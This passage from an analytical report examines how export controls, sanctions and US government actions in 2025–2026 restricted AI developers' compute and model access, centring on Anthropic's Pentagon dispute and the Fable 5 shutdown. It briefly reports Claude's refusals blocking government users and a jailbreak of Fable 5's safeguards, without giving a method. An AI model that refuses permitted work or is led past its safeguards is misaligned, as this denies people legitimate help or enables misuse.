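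People who think the controls work point to the small share of the world's AI compute that Chinese companies own. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. His remark is somewhat credible because DeepSeek was then showing how much it could do with few chips, and had little reason to make excuses.

Sceptics reply that three years of controls have not clearly widened the gap between US and Chinese models. They also argue that Chinese developers have learned to train models cheaply because chips are scarce, and that Huawei has gained a protected market. Their best example is Zhipu, which produced its strongest models after the US government added it to the Entity List. But a steady gap does not prove that the controls had no effect, because Chinese developers might have caught up without them. Measuring the gap in months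 can also mislead, because a seven-month gap covers a larger difference in ability when progress speeds up.

Smuggling and legal renting make the effect of export controls harder to measure. Smugglers have supplied some chips that the rules should have stopped, and US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia processors. Renting supplied more compute than smuggling until November 2026, when BIS restricted it. Because the controls had left this large source of compute open, their effect since 2022 may be a poor guide to what will happen now.

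Chinese developers may have kept up partly through distillation, or learning from American models. If so, the small gap understated the effect of having fewer chips. American developers strengthened their defences against distillation in the same months that BIS closed the rental route, so if Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell which change was responsible.

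## What happens when sanctions reach a cloud customer?

Although Zhipu is on the Entity List, it can still rent computers from Americans and sell shares to them. It could do neither if it were on the main US sanctions list. Unlike export controls, sanctions forbid almost any dealing with a named party, so a cloud company may be breaking the law if it rents that party one old server or keeps its email running.

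### What a US or EU listing requires

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps the main US sanctions list. When OFAC adds a name, American citizens and companies must stop doing business with that party at once. Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026) explains that they must also block any of its property they hold, which means freezing it without taking ownership, and report it to OFAC. Model weights that a sanctioned developer stores with an American cloud company would probably count as the developer's property. If so, the cloud company couldn't return them without a licence.

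OFAC also treats a company as blocked if listed parties own at least half of it, even if the company isn't on the list itself. BIS borrowed this idea when it tried to extend the Entity List in 2025.

The US sanctions list affects foreign suppliers too. Baker McKenzie's *OFAC Publishes Regulations to Implement the Executive Order Imposing Sanctions* describes two risks for a non-American company. The company can be liable for "causing" an American to break the rules, for example by sending a payment through a New York bank. The US can also put the company on the list for giving a listed party "material support". The second would be worse for a European cloud company, because the company would lose its American banks, software and chips.

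An EU listing is similar but narrower. It freezes the listed party's assets and prohibits providing it with money or "economic resources", which include intangible assets that the party could use to get money, goods or services. The rules apply to EU citizens and companies, and to any business done at least partly in the EU. A software licence might be an economic resource, but it is less clear whether running someone's email is, and lawyers could reasonably disagree.

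### Licences, penalties and the case for stopping too much

Governments make exceptions to sanctions through licences. Anyone can rely on a general licence without applying for it. For example, when the US sanctioned four officials of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in August 2025, OFAC gave people until 19 September to wind down their dealings with them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Sanctions ICC Judges Prosecutors* (2025). A specific licence covers only the applicant. OFAC's *License No. ICC-EO14203-2025-1405217-1*, for instance, names one man, expires in August 2027 and is not transferable.

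A company can owe a civil penalty even if it did not know its customer was on the sanctions list. In October 2026 the freight company Pegasus Worldwide Logistics agreed to pay $175,015 after it helped import one machine from a listed supplier and answered a subpoena late, according to OFAC's *International Criminal Court Designation and General Licenses* (2026). Microsoft paid OFAC nearly $3 million in 2023 over 1,339 apparent violations, most of them involving blocked Russian companies or people in Crimea.

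Refusing service carries much less legal risk than continuing it. American and EU law both protect companies that refuse in good faith because they believe sanctions require it, and EU law also bars listed parties from enforcing many claims over affected contracts. A cloud company in doubt therefore has good reason to stop service before studying the rules.

### Nayara Energy, July 2025

Nayara Energy runs a 400,000-barrel-a-day oil refinery at Vadinar in western India. It has about 8% of the country's refining capacity and 7% of its filling stations, according to S&P Global. On 18 July 2025 the EU listed Nayara in a package of sanctions against Russia, mainly because the Russian oil company Rosneft owned 49.13% of it. The EU named Nayara itself, so it made no difference that Rosneft's stake was just under the half needed to trigger the US ownership rule.

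Within ten days of the EU sanctions on Nayara, an Indian refiner, Microsoft had cut off its services. Employees lost their email, collaboration tools and the data they kept in Microsoft's cloud without warning, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft suspends Nayara's digital tool access after EU sanctions*. Nayara, which had paid for its licences in full, accused Microsoft of acting solely on its "unilateral interpretation" of EU law, in a statement quoted by WorldECR's *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner sues Microsoft over service suspension* (2025). Nayara's argument had some force, because it was an Indian company buying from Microsoft's Indian subsidiary, and India does not recognise other governments' unilateral sanctions.

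Nayara asked the Delhi High Court for an interim injunction under India's Arbitration and Conciliation Act, which allows a court to protect one side while the parties arbitrate their dispute. On Monday 28 July the court issued notice to Microsoft. Microsoft restored the services on Wednesday, before the hearing. The court then closed the case in Nayara's favour, told Microsoft to deal with any further problems and left Nayara free to return if they recurred, as WorldECR (2025) reported.

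Microsoft gave no public legal reason for either decision. When it restored the services, it said it was committed to supporting all its customers and was talking to the EU about keeping Nayara's service running, according to Lokmat Times' *Microsoft restores services to Russian oil firm Nayara Energy after court case* (2025). Nayara was still on the EU list that day. Microsoft is unlikely to have restored everything if its lawyers thought EU law clearly forbade it, so the original shutdown probably went further than the law required. Microsoft restored the services before a judge ruled on the question.

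The harm to Nayara is hard to measure. Outlook Business reported that internal operations collapsed immediately, but Nayara later said there had been "no disruption to business continuity", according to ThePrint. Nayara cut the refinery's output that month, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts.

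Parler also sued within days of losing its service, but the judge refused to restore it. Nayara was in a stronger position because it had not broken Microsoft's rules and could sue in a country whose courts had no duty to enforce the sanctions. A sanctioned company inside the EU would have had a much weaker case.

### The International Criminal Court and Microsoft

The International Criminal Court tries people for war crimes and other grave offences. In 2024 it issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister over the war in Gaza. On 6 February 2025 President Trump signed an order that allowed sanctions on people who had taken part in such cases. The order named the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Administration Establishes International Criminal Court Related Sanctions*.

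In May 2025 the Associated Press, citing ICC staff, reported that Microsoft had cancelled the email address of Karim Khan, the ICC prosecutor, and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. It also reported that his bank accounts in Britain were blocked, so the US sanctions affected him even in his home country. De Martin (2025) quotes the story in *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*.

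Microsoft has described the disconnection in several ways. In a statement to Danish journalists, Microsoft (2025) confirmed "the disconnection of its sanctioned official from Microsoft services" but did not say who had disconnected him. It said it had never suspended its services to the court as a whole. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, repeated this to Politico, according to Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC*. In June, Satariano and Smialek (2025) reported in *The New York Times* that Microsoft had suspended the account after consulting the court and had since changed its policy.

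Microsoft vice-president Hugh Milward went further in February 2026, telling British MPs that the decision to cut Khan off had been the court's, because an organisation controls its own users' accounts, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). Microsoft later apologised to the committee and asked it to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. The correction makes it harder to believe that the court acted alone. It seems clear that Microsoft and the court discussed Khan's account for some time, and that Microsoft kept serving everyone else.

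Cutting off only Khan may have been close to the minimum US law required, because he was on the sanctions list and his employer, which paid for the account, was not. If the US listed an AI developer's chief executive but not the company, a cloud provider could likewise cut off only the chief executive, unless that person owned at least half of the company.

In October 2025 the ICC confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from Germany, according to Digital Watch's *ICC to replace Microsoft Office with European open-source platform*. By September 2026 it had decided to drop every system owned by a company under US jurisdiction, according to CNews' *Больше никакой Америки. Международный уголовный суд полностью отказывается от ИТ-сервисов из США* (2026). Later that month, Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met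 Microsoft* (2026) reported that the court had stopped using Microsoft's software. The move had taken most of a year, far longer than the 30 days a wind-down licence would have allowed.

On 9 October 2026 the US put the whole International Criminal Court on its sanctions list. Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to ban transactions with the court and cripple "its ability to operate". That day OFAC also issued four general licences that made the sanctions much less drastic. One permits activities needed to keep the court running and lasts 180 days, until early April 2027, according to Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026). Another covers telecommunications and enterprise software. It has no end date, according to a Dutch newspaper report relayed by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026).

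American technology companies may therefore keep supplying the court with the software it had just replaced. But OFAC can change or revoke a general licence at any time, so the court's decision to leave still makes sense. An AI developer would also need a broader licence than this one, since "enterprise software" does not obviously include renting thousands of chips to train a model.

ProcoliX, a Dutch company that provides cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts with the International Criminal Court (ICC) for fear of US sanctions, according to CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе. ИТ-компании рвут связи с Международным уголовным судом* (2026). At that point the US had listed only individual officials, not the court itself. ProcoliX was probably worried that the court would be listed later, or about the rule on material support. Choosing a cloud company outside the United States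 therefore only partly protects a customer that fears American sanctions.

The International Criminal Court has little to gain by suing a supplier that US law forbids from serving it, so it would have to challenge the US government instead. Three of its judges are doing that and asking for the order behind the sanctions to be overturned, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*. They are unlikely to get an answer as quickly as Nayara did.

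### Russia after 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western cloud companies pulled back before most of the relevant laws existed. Within about two weeks, Microsoft suspended new sales in Russia, and Amazon and Google stopped accepting new Russian cloud customers. Sanctions barred them from serving particular banks and companies, but neither the US nor the EU had a general ban on selling cloud services to Russians. The companies chose to stop new business but mostly let existing customers stay, a much milder withdrawal than the one Nayara experienced.

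Legal duties came later, in stages. The EU banned IT consultancy for Russian companies and the Russian government in October 2022, and extended the ban to some business and design software in December 2023. In March 2024 Microsoft told Russian companies that it would shut off some of its cloud products because of the EU rules. The US followed on 12 September 2024, two and a half years after the first withdrawals, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *U.S., UK and EU Sanctions Alignment* (2024).

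The American ban applies to everyone in Russia, not just listed names, but covers only certain services. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *New U.S. sanctions and export controls target Russia and change screening expectations* (2024) lists IT consultancy, application design, and support and cloud services for software that companies use to manage their business or to design and make products. Software that needs no export licence for Russia is exempt, according to JD Supra. A Russian start-up that rented an ordinary server to host its website might therefore still have been a lawful customer, in which case an American cloud company that dropped it was making a commercial decision.

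None of the customers in the Nayara, ICC and Russian cases was an AI developer that lost its rented compute to sanctions. Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, develops AI and has been under US blocking sanctions since April 2022. The bank released a chatbot, GigaChat, a year later. It had installed its own supercomputers with Nvidia chips before the invasion, so no foreign cloud company could switch them off, but it could not easily replace them with newer ones. A developer that rented all its compute from American companies would be much worse off on the day the US sanctioned it.

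### Europe's attempts to depend less on American clouds

The ICC case alarmed European governments because they use the same suppliers. *US sanctions force The Netherlands off Microsoft* (Haslam, 2026) reports that the Dutch government is testing its own open-source workplace software and expects the first release at the end of 2027. A spokesperson for Germany's state-owned ZenDiS, which develops openDesk, told the broadcaster DW that ZenDiS regards all data in American databases as potentially at risk. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein has moved about 30,000 government workplaces to open-source software.

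Microsoft has tried to keep these customers. Milward told the British MPs that the company would defend government customers in US courts "all the way to the extreme end", and that its Azure Local product could keep some work running for a time without a connection to Microsoft. These promises may help if a judge is willing to suspend an order, but Microsoft would have to obey the order while it remained in force.

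So far these replacements mostly cover documents, email and video calls. An AI developer in Europe also needs thousands of advanced chips, and American companies own most of the world's supply. A European government can move its civil servants to openDesk in a year or two, but it has no substitute for the machines that train a large model.

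## Can a government make suppliers drop a developer in its own country?

Sanctions and export controls mostly target foreigners. But in February 2026 the US government tried to cut off Anthropic, an American company, from every firm that does business with the US military. Those firms include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply much of Anthropic's compute. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed the order, though the government won a narrower part of the dispute in September.

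### The dispute over military use of Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its ordinary ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons find and attack targets without a person deciding. Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, set out this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

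In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". In January Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put such a clause in every Pentagon AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two of them.

In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, Anthropic objected to the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons because it did not think current models were reliable enough. It objected to their use in mass domestic surveillance because it regarded such surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights. It also told the Pentagon that existing law was not written for the kind of surveillance AI makes possible. If that is right, a promise to stay within the law protects Americans less than it appears to.

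Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February that the concerns were understandable but that no supplier would hold a veto over the military. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, argued in court that a supplier that can withhold critical technology or attach conditions to it creates an operational risk, even if it never intends sabotage.

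Taken at their word, neither side wanted the disputed uses at the time. They disagreed about who would decide unclear cases. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. An officer in the middle of an operation could reasonably find that unworkable.

However, the limits existed only on paper, because once a Claude model is running on a military system, Anthropic can't see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. Michael told the California court in March that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. A week later he dropped that claim and relied instead on the risk that the company might tamper with a future version. In the other lawsuit, the government was still arguing in May that Anthropic might switch Claude off at any time, according to Axios'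 *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

### Hegseth's order to military contractors

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which bars a supplier's products from certain government contracts. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

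More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation on X about an hour later. He added that, effective immediately, no "contractor, supplier, or partner" of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

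Read literally, the order covered computing that Amazon sold to Anthropic as well as anything Anthropic sold to Amazon. Amazon, Google and Microsoft share a Pentagon cloud contract with Oracle, worth up to $9 billion, so each would have had to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. On cloud revenue alone, Anthropic would have been the easy choice, because the whole $9 billion, spread over several years and four companies, is less than a tenth of what Anthropic promised Amazon in April. But the three companies do plenty of other business with the government and need its approval for mergers and chip exports, so they could lose far more than one contract by defying a defence secretary.

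### What the two statutes allow

Hegseth's formal notices, which reached Anthropic on 4 March, relied on two procurement laws that let the Pentagon keep risky technology out of its own systems.

Congress wrote section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code in 2010, when it was worried about attacks through the global market for computer parts and software. The section defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system, such as one that controls weapons or handles intelligence. The Secretary can bar a company from supplying those systems, directly or as a subcontractor. He must first find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and he must tell Congress which measures he considered.

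The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) explains that it covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" an agency's information technology. An agency can refuse contracts with a supplier and bar subcontracts that use the supplier for the agency's work. The supplier normally gets notice and a chance to respond beforehand, but the head of the agency can postpone both for urgent reasons of national security.

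Neither law covers what a military contractor does for its other customers. If Microsoft builds a logistics system for the army, the statutes could stop it from putting Claude into that system, but not from offering Claude to a bank. Renting machines to Anthropic would be even further outside their scope, because that puts nothing of Anthropic's into a military system. Anthropic made the same basic argument on the day of Hegseth's post, telling customers that section 3252 covered only the use of Claude on Pentagon contracts.

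### How Amazon, Google and Microsoft responded

The three cloud companies adopted the narrow reading within days of the formal notices. Microsoft said its lawyers had concluded that Claude could stay available to every customer except the Pentagon. Google said it could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence. Amazon told customers they could continue using Claude for anything except Pentagon work, and offered to help them move that work to other models. Microsoft also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the California case.

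The companies took these positions before any court had ruled. As investors in Anthropic and resellers of Claude, they had strong commercial reasons to prefer the narrow reading. Their reading was also a good one, and the government later conceded its main point.

A smaller developer on AWS's standard terms might have fared worse. Those terms let AWS end service in response to government requests, and Hegseth's post arguably counted as one, whether or not he had the power to enforce it.

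### The California case

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because Congress requires challenges under the 2018 Act to go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Its other claims went to Judge Lin in California.

On 26 March Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction that suspended Trump's directive, Hegseth's order to contractors and the section 3252 designation. She left the Pentagon free to buy its AI elsewhere. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, but did not ask for an emergency stay. Both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

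In her final decision on 27 August, Judge Lin ordered the Pentagon to rescind the blacklisting, The Information reported. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She also held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252, which she read as aimed at covert sabotage rather than open disagreement over contract terms.

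The government's conduct damaged its case. Its full rationale was a four-page memo that Michael signed on 2 March, one business day after Hegseth announced the decision. The regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the Pentagon used one from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. On 4 March, after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. By April the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos, Anthropic's newest model.

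The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic. But he had never withdrawn it, and government lawyers had refused to agree to an injunction against it. Judge Lin pointed out that the Pentagon could enforce such a ban quietly by denying future contracts to companies that ignored it. That is probably the most serious threat to a cloud company, because the company would struggle to prove why it had lost a bid.

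Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by telling agencies to stop using its products. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal.

### The D.C. Circuit case

The Washington judges, however, refused on 8 April to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 Act. They accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). But the United States had gone to war with Iran the day after Hegseth's post. The court weighed what it called "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing the Pentagon's AI supply in wartime, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in Clearinghouse's database of civil rights cases.

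At the hearing on 19 May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). They ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting.

The majority held that the 2018 Act does not require bad intent. It read "manipulate" as a word that can simply mean to control a system, and "deny" as one that can mean to decline to allow a function. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and the court noted that these restrictions had stopped government users more than once, including staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who had used the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic and a military software supplier had also discussed the use of Claude in an operation abroad, which left the Pentagon unsure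 whether the model would do what it needed. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

Judge Henderson argued that Congress had written the Act against "nefarious actors" who use deception. She wrote that the majority's reading makes any contractor a supply-chain risk if it is willing to enforce limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for favouring a dictionary over Congress's own account of the threat.

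The different wording of the statutes explains part of the conflict between the two courts, since it is easier to call Anthropic "any person" than "an adversary". But the courts also disagreed about why the government acted, which the wording can't explain. Judge Lin found that the government was retaliating for speech, while the D.C. Circuit found that it was responding to the refusal of a contract term.

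The table compares the four measures. Only Hegseth's order to contractors threatened Anthropic's compute.

| Measure | What it forbade | Would it stop Amazon renting machines to Anthropic? | Latest known ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's directive, 27 February | Use of Anthropic's technology by federal agencies | No | Unlawful retaliation (California, August) |
| Hegseth's order to contractors, 27 February | Any business between military contractors and Anthropic | Yes, if it were valid | Unlawful (California, August) |
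| Section 3252 designation, 3 March | Anthropic's products in national security systems | No | Unlawful (California, August) |
| Exclusion under the 2018 Act, 3 March | Claude in the Pentagon's systems and in contractors' work for it | No | Upheld (D.C. Circuit, September) |

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). By 20 November the court had not decided whether to rehear it. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

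If the September ruling stands, cloud companies may also be at risk. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a lawyer for the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, warns that the ruling treats open, ordinary licence terms like hostile acts. If Amazon, Google or Microsoft told the Pentagon it would enforce its acceptable use policy against a military project, the Pentagon could use the majority's reasoning to exclude that company too. The government would then have more leverage over Anthropic's suppliers, though the Act would still not let it order them to drop Anthropic.

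### The Defense Production Act and emergency powers

The US government could act against a supplier more directly under the Defense Production Act of 1950 than under either procurement law. The act lets the president make a company accept government orders and fill them before other customers' orders. President Trump used it in 2020 to make General Motors produce ventilators. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to make AI developers report large training runs, but Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

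Hegseth threatened to use the Act on Anthropic itself to get Claude without the two limits. Judge Lin thought this undermined his case, because using the Act would have implied that the company was essential to national security, while the designation implied that it was a danger.

Anthropic could have used exceptions in the Act's regulations. A company may normally reject a priority order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale, or if it doesn't supply the product. Anthropic could have argued that its usage limits were regular terms. The Pentagon could have replied that Anthropic had already relaxed its terms for the military, and the Commerce Department can override the exceptions. The Pentagon would have had more trouble defending a demand that Anthropic retrain Claude, because Anthropic had never supplied the retrained product. No court had to decide, because Hegseth chose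 the designation instead.

The government could use the Act on a cloud company to take machines away from a developer without naming it. Suppose the Pentagon placed a priority order with Amazon for 100,000 chips when Amazon had none to spare. Amazon would have to fill the order first, perhaps with chips that Anthropic was using. The Act protects companies that comply from claims for damages, so Anthropic probably couldn't recover its losses from Amazon. Anthropic could still sue the government. If it had evidence that the order was meant to punish it, it could make the free speech argument that persuaded Judge Lin.

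The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is the basis for most US sanctions, including those on the International Criminal Court. A president who has declared an emergency can use it to forbid Americans from dealing with a person or company. Neither Trump nor Hegseth mentioned the act in their posts, though Trump threatened Anthropic with the "Full Power of the Presidency" if it did not help with the phase-out.

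The 1977 Act is poorly suited to a domestic dispute. The threat must come at least substantially from abroad, and the president can block only property in which a foreigner has an interest. A president might argue that Anthropic's property qualifies because the company has foreign investors. In 2002 a federal appeals court let the Treasury freeze the assets of an Illinois charity because its money was meant for people abroad. Applying the Act to a technology company because it has some foreign shareholders would go well beyond that ruling.

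Courts have also limited the 1977 Act in cases with a much clearer foreign element. In 2020 Trump tried to use it to stop American companies from providing services, including internet hosting, to the Chinese-owned app TikTok. Federal judges blocked the ban, mainly because the Act exempts personal communications and informational materials. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the Act does not authorise tariffs.

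A president with no statute to rely on is in a weak position. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. When the government next acted against Anthropic, in June 2026, it used export control law.

### The effect on compute and on customers

No supplier is known to have taken compute away from Anthropic because of the designation. Amazon signed its deal for more than $100 billion in April, while the exclusion under the 2018 Act was in force. SpaceX, a large military contractor, rented Anthropic a whole data centre in May. Suppliers did not have to resist Hegseth's order to contractors for long, because Judge Lin suspended it after 27 days. But the cloud companies had taken their positions three weeks before the injunction, which suggests they did not need a judge's protection to keep supplying the company.

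Anthropic's customers reacted much more strongly. Federal agencies began dropping Claude within hours of Trump's post. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it at once, and the State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude from their systems.

Private customers also worried about being associated with Anthropic, and more than 100 businesses contacted the company about it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency that neither Pentagon designation covered.

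Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars in 2026. The government answered that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring. Judge Lin gave this little weight because the injunction was already in place. Still, Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter, so it does not seem to have suffered lasting damage outside government work.

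Some military contractors may yet drop Claude altogether, even though the September ruling covers only their work for the Pentagon. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised them to consider that step after the ruling, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Like a cloud company unsure about sanctions, a contractor may find it safer to stop more than the law requires. Contractors can also switch to another AI model much more easily than a cloud company can replace Anthropic.

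## Can a government stop a model being served without touching the computers?

Hegseth's order to military contractors in February 2026 could have cut off Anthropic's compute, but its suppliers kept providing it. In June the US government directly restricted who could use Anthropic's two newest models, and within hours nobody could use them. Anthropic kept all the chips it rented and went on serving its older models.

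### From launch to shutdown in three days

On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share one underlying model but have different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 went only to a small group of organisations that use it to defend computer systems. Anyone could use Fable 5, but smaller AI systems called classifiers checked each request and blocked most cybersecurity work.

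That week researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and told Anthropic. On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Herrera and Nolan, *The week that changed AI*, 2026). At least five other companies also called officials (Axios, *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Amazon left Anthropic's machines running, but its warning probably helped take Fable 5 offline.

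Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. The deadline passed, and at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

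According to Axios' timeline, Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw the models voluntarily, and that deadline passed almost three hours before the order arrived. The order took effect immediately. Some later accounts instead describe the 90 minutes as the time Anthropic had to obey the order.

### How using a model became an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a single company that it now needs an export licence. BIS does not have to consult the public first. According to S&P Global, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that other departments had not reviewed the Anthropic letter and did not need to.

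Anthropic now needed a licence to provide either model to any country or to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to wording quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The term here covers foreign organisations and anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident.

The order reached people inside the United States through the deemed export rule. If a company releases controlled technology to a French engineer working in California on a temporary visa, the law treats this as an export to France, even if nothing leaves the building. The rule also applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff.

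Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation on goods that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Neither had previously been used to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

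Lawyers disagreed about whether a person who uses a model receives any controlled technology. A user sends a question and gets an answer, while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. BIS's long-standing opinion that remote computing is not an export also supported the view that the user receives none. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds a comparison with ordinary software, where the deemed export rule covers source code, which programmers can read, but not the finished program that a computer runs, even though an expert could work backwards from the program to the code.

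The government had two possible replies. One was that access may transfer some of the technology, because a foreign laboratory can train its own model on the answers it gets (distillation). The other was that the answers might count as technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that the rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which could include instructions for a cyberattack.

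The second reply is stronger, but it supports banning particular answers better than banning the whole model. It would justify the wider ban only if Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block the dangerous answers, which was the point in dispute. Rozenshtein considers the order's legal basis plausible, while the Harvard essay calls the theory that access is a release "a considerable stretch".

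Other official actions suggest doubt about whether BIS can control remote access. The Remote Access Security Act, a House bill, would have been unnecessary if BIS already had this power. In November, BIS restricted Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres by requiring a licence for the chips, so it did not have to treat renting out computing power as an export.

No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. It dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. Even a strong case would have faced obstacles, because the 2018 Act exempts most export control decisions from the ordinary procedures for challenging a federal agency.

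### Why Americans lost access too

In principle, Anthropic could have continued to serve US citizens and permanent residents, but it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality when a request arrived. An internet address shows only a computer's approximate location, so a French engineer in California would look the same as her American colleague.

Business customers made the problem worse. If an American software company with 200 employees built Fable 5 into its product, Anthropic would receive requests from one account and could not see who typed them. Some of those requests would need a licence if two employees were Indian citizens on work visas, or if the product had customers in Mexico. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to look for internal tools that used the models indirectly, because a foreign employee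 could reach the models without opening Claude.

Lutnick threatened criminal and civil action, and a wilful violation of the 2018 Act can bring up to 20 years in prison. Faced with these penalties, Anthropic temporarily cut off all the models' users rather than risk serving some of them illegally.

The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka argues that the shutdown would have been much narrower if Anthropic had collected its users' nationality, which it avoids doing for privacy reasons. That is probably true for individual subscribers, but nationality data would help less with business accounts unless every customer also checked its own staff and users. Asking hundreds of millions of people for passports would also drive many of them away and create a database that hackers would want to steal.

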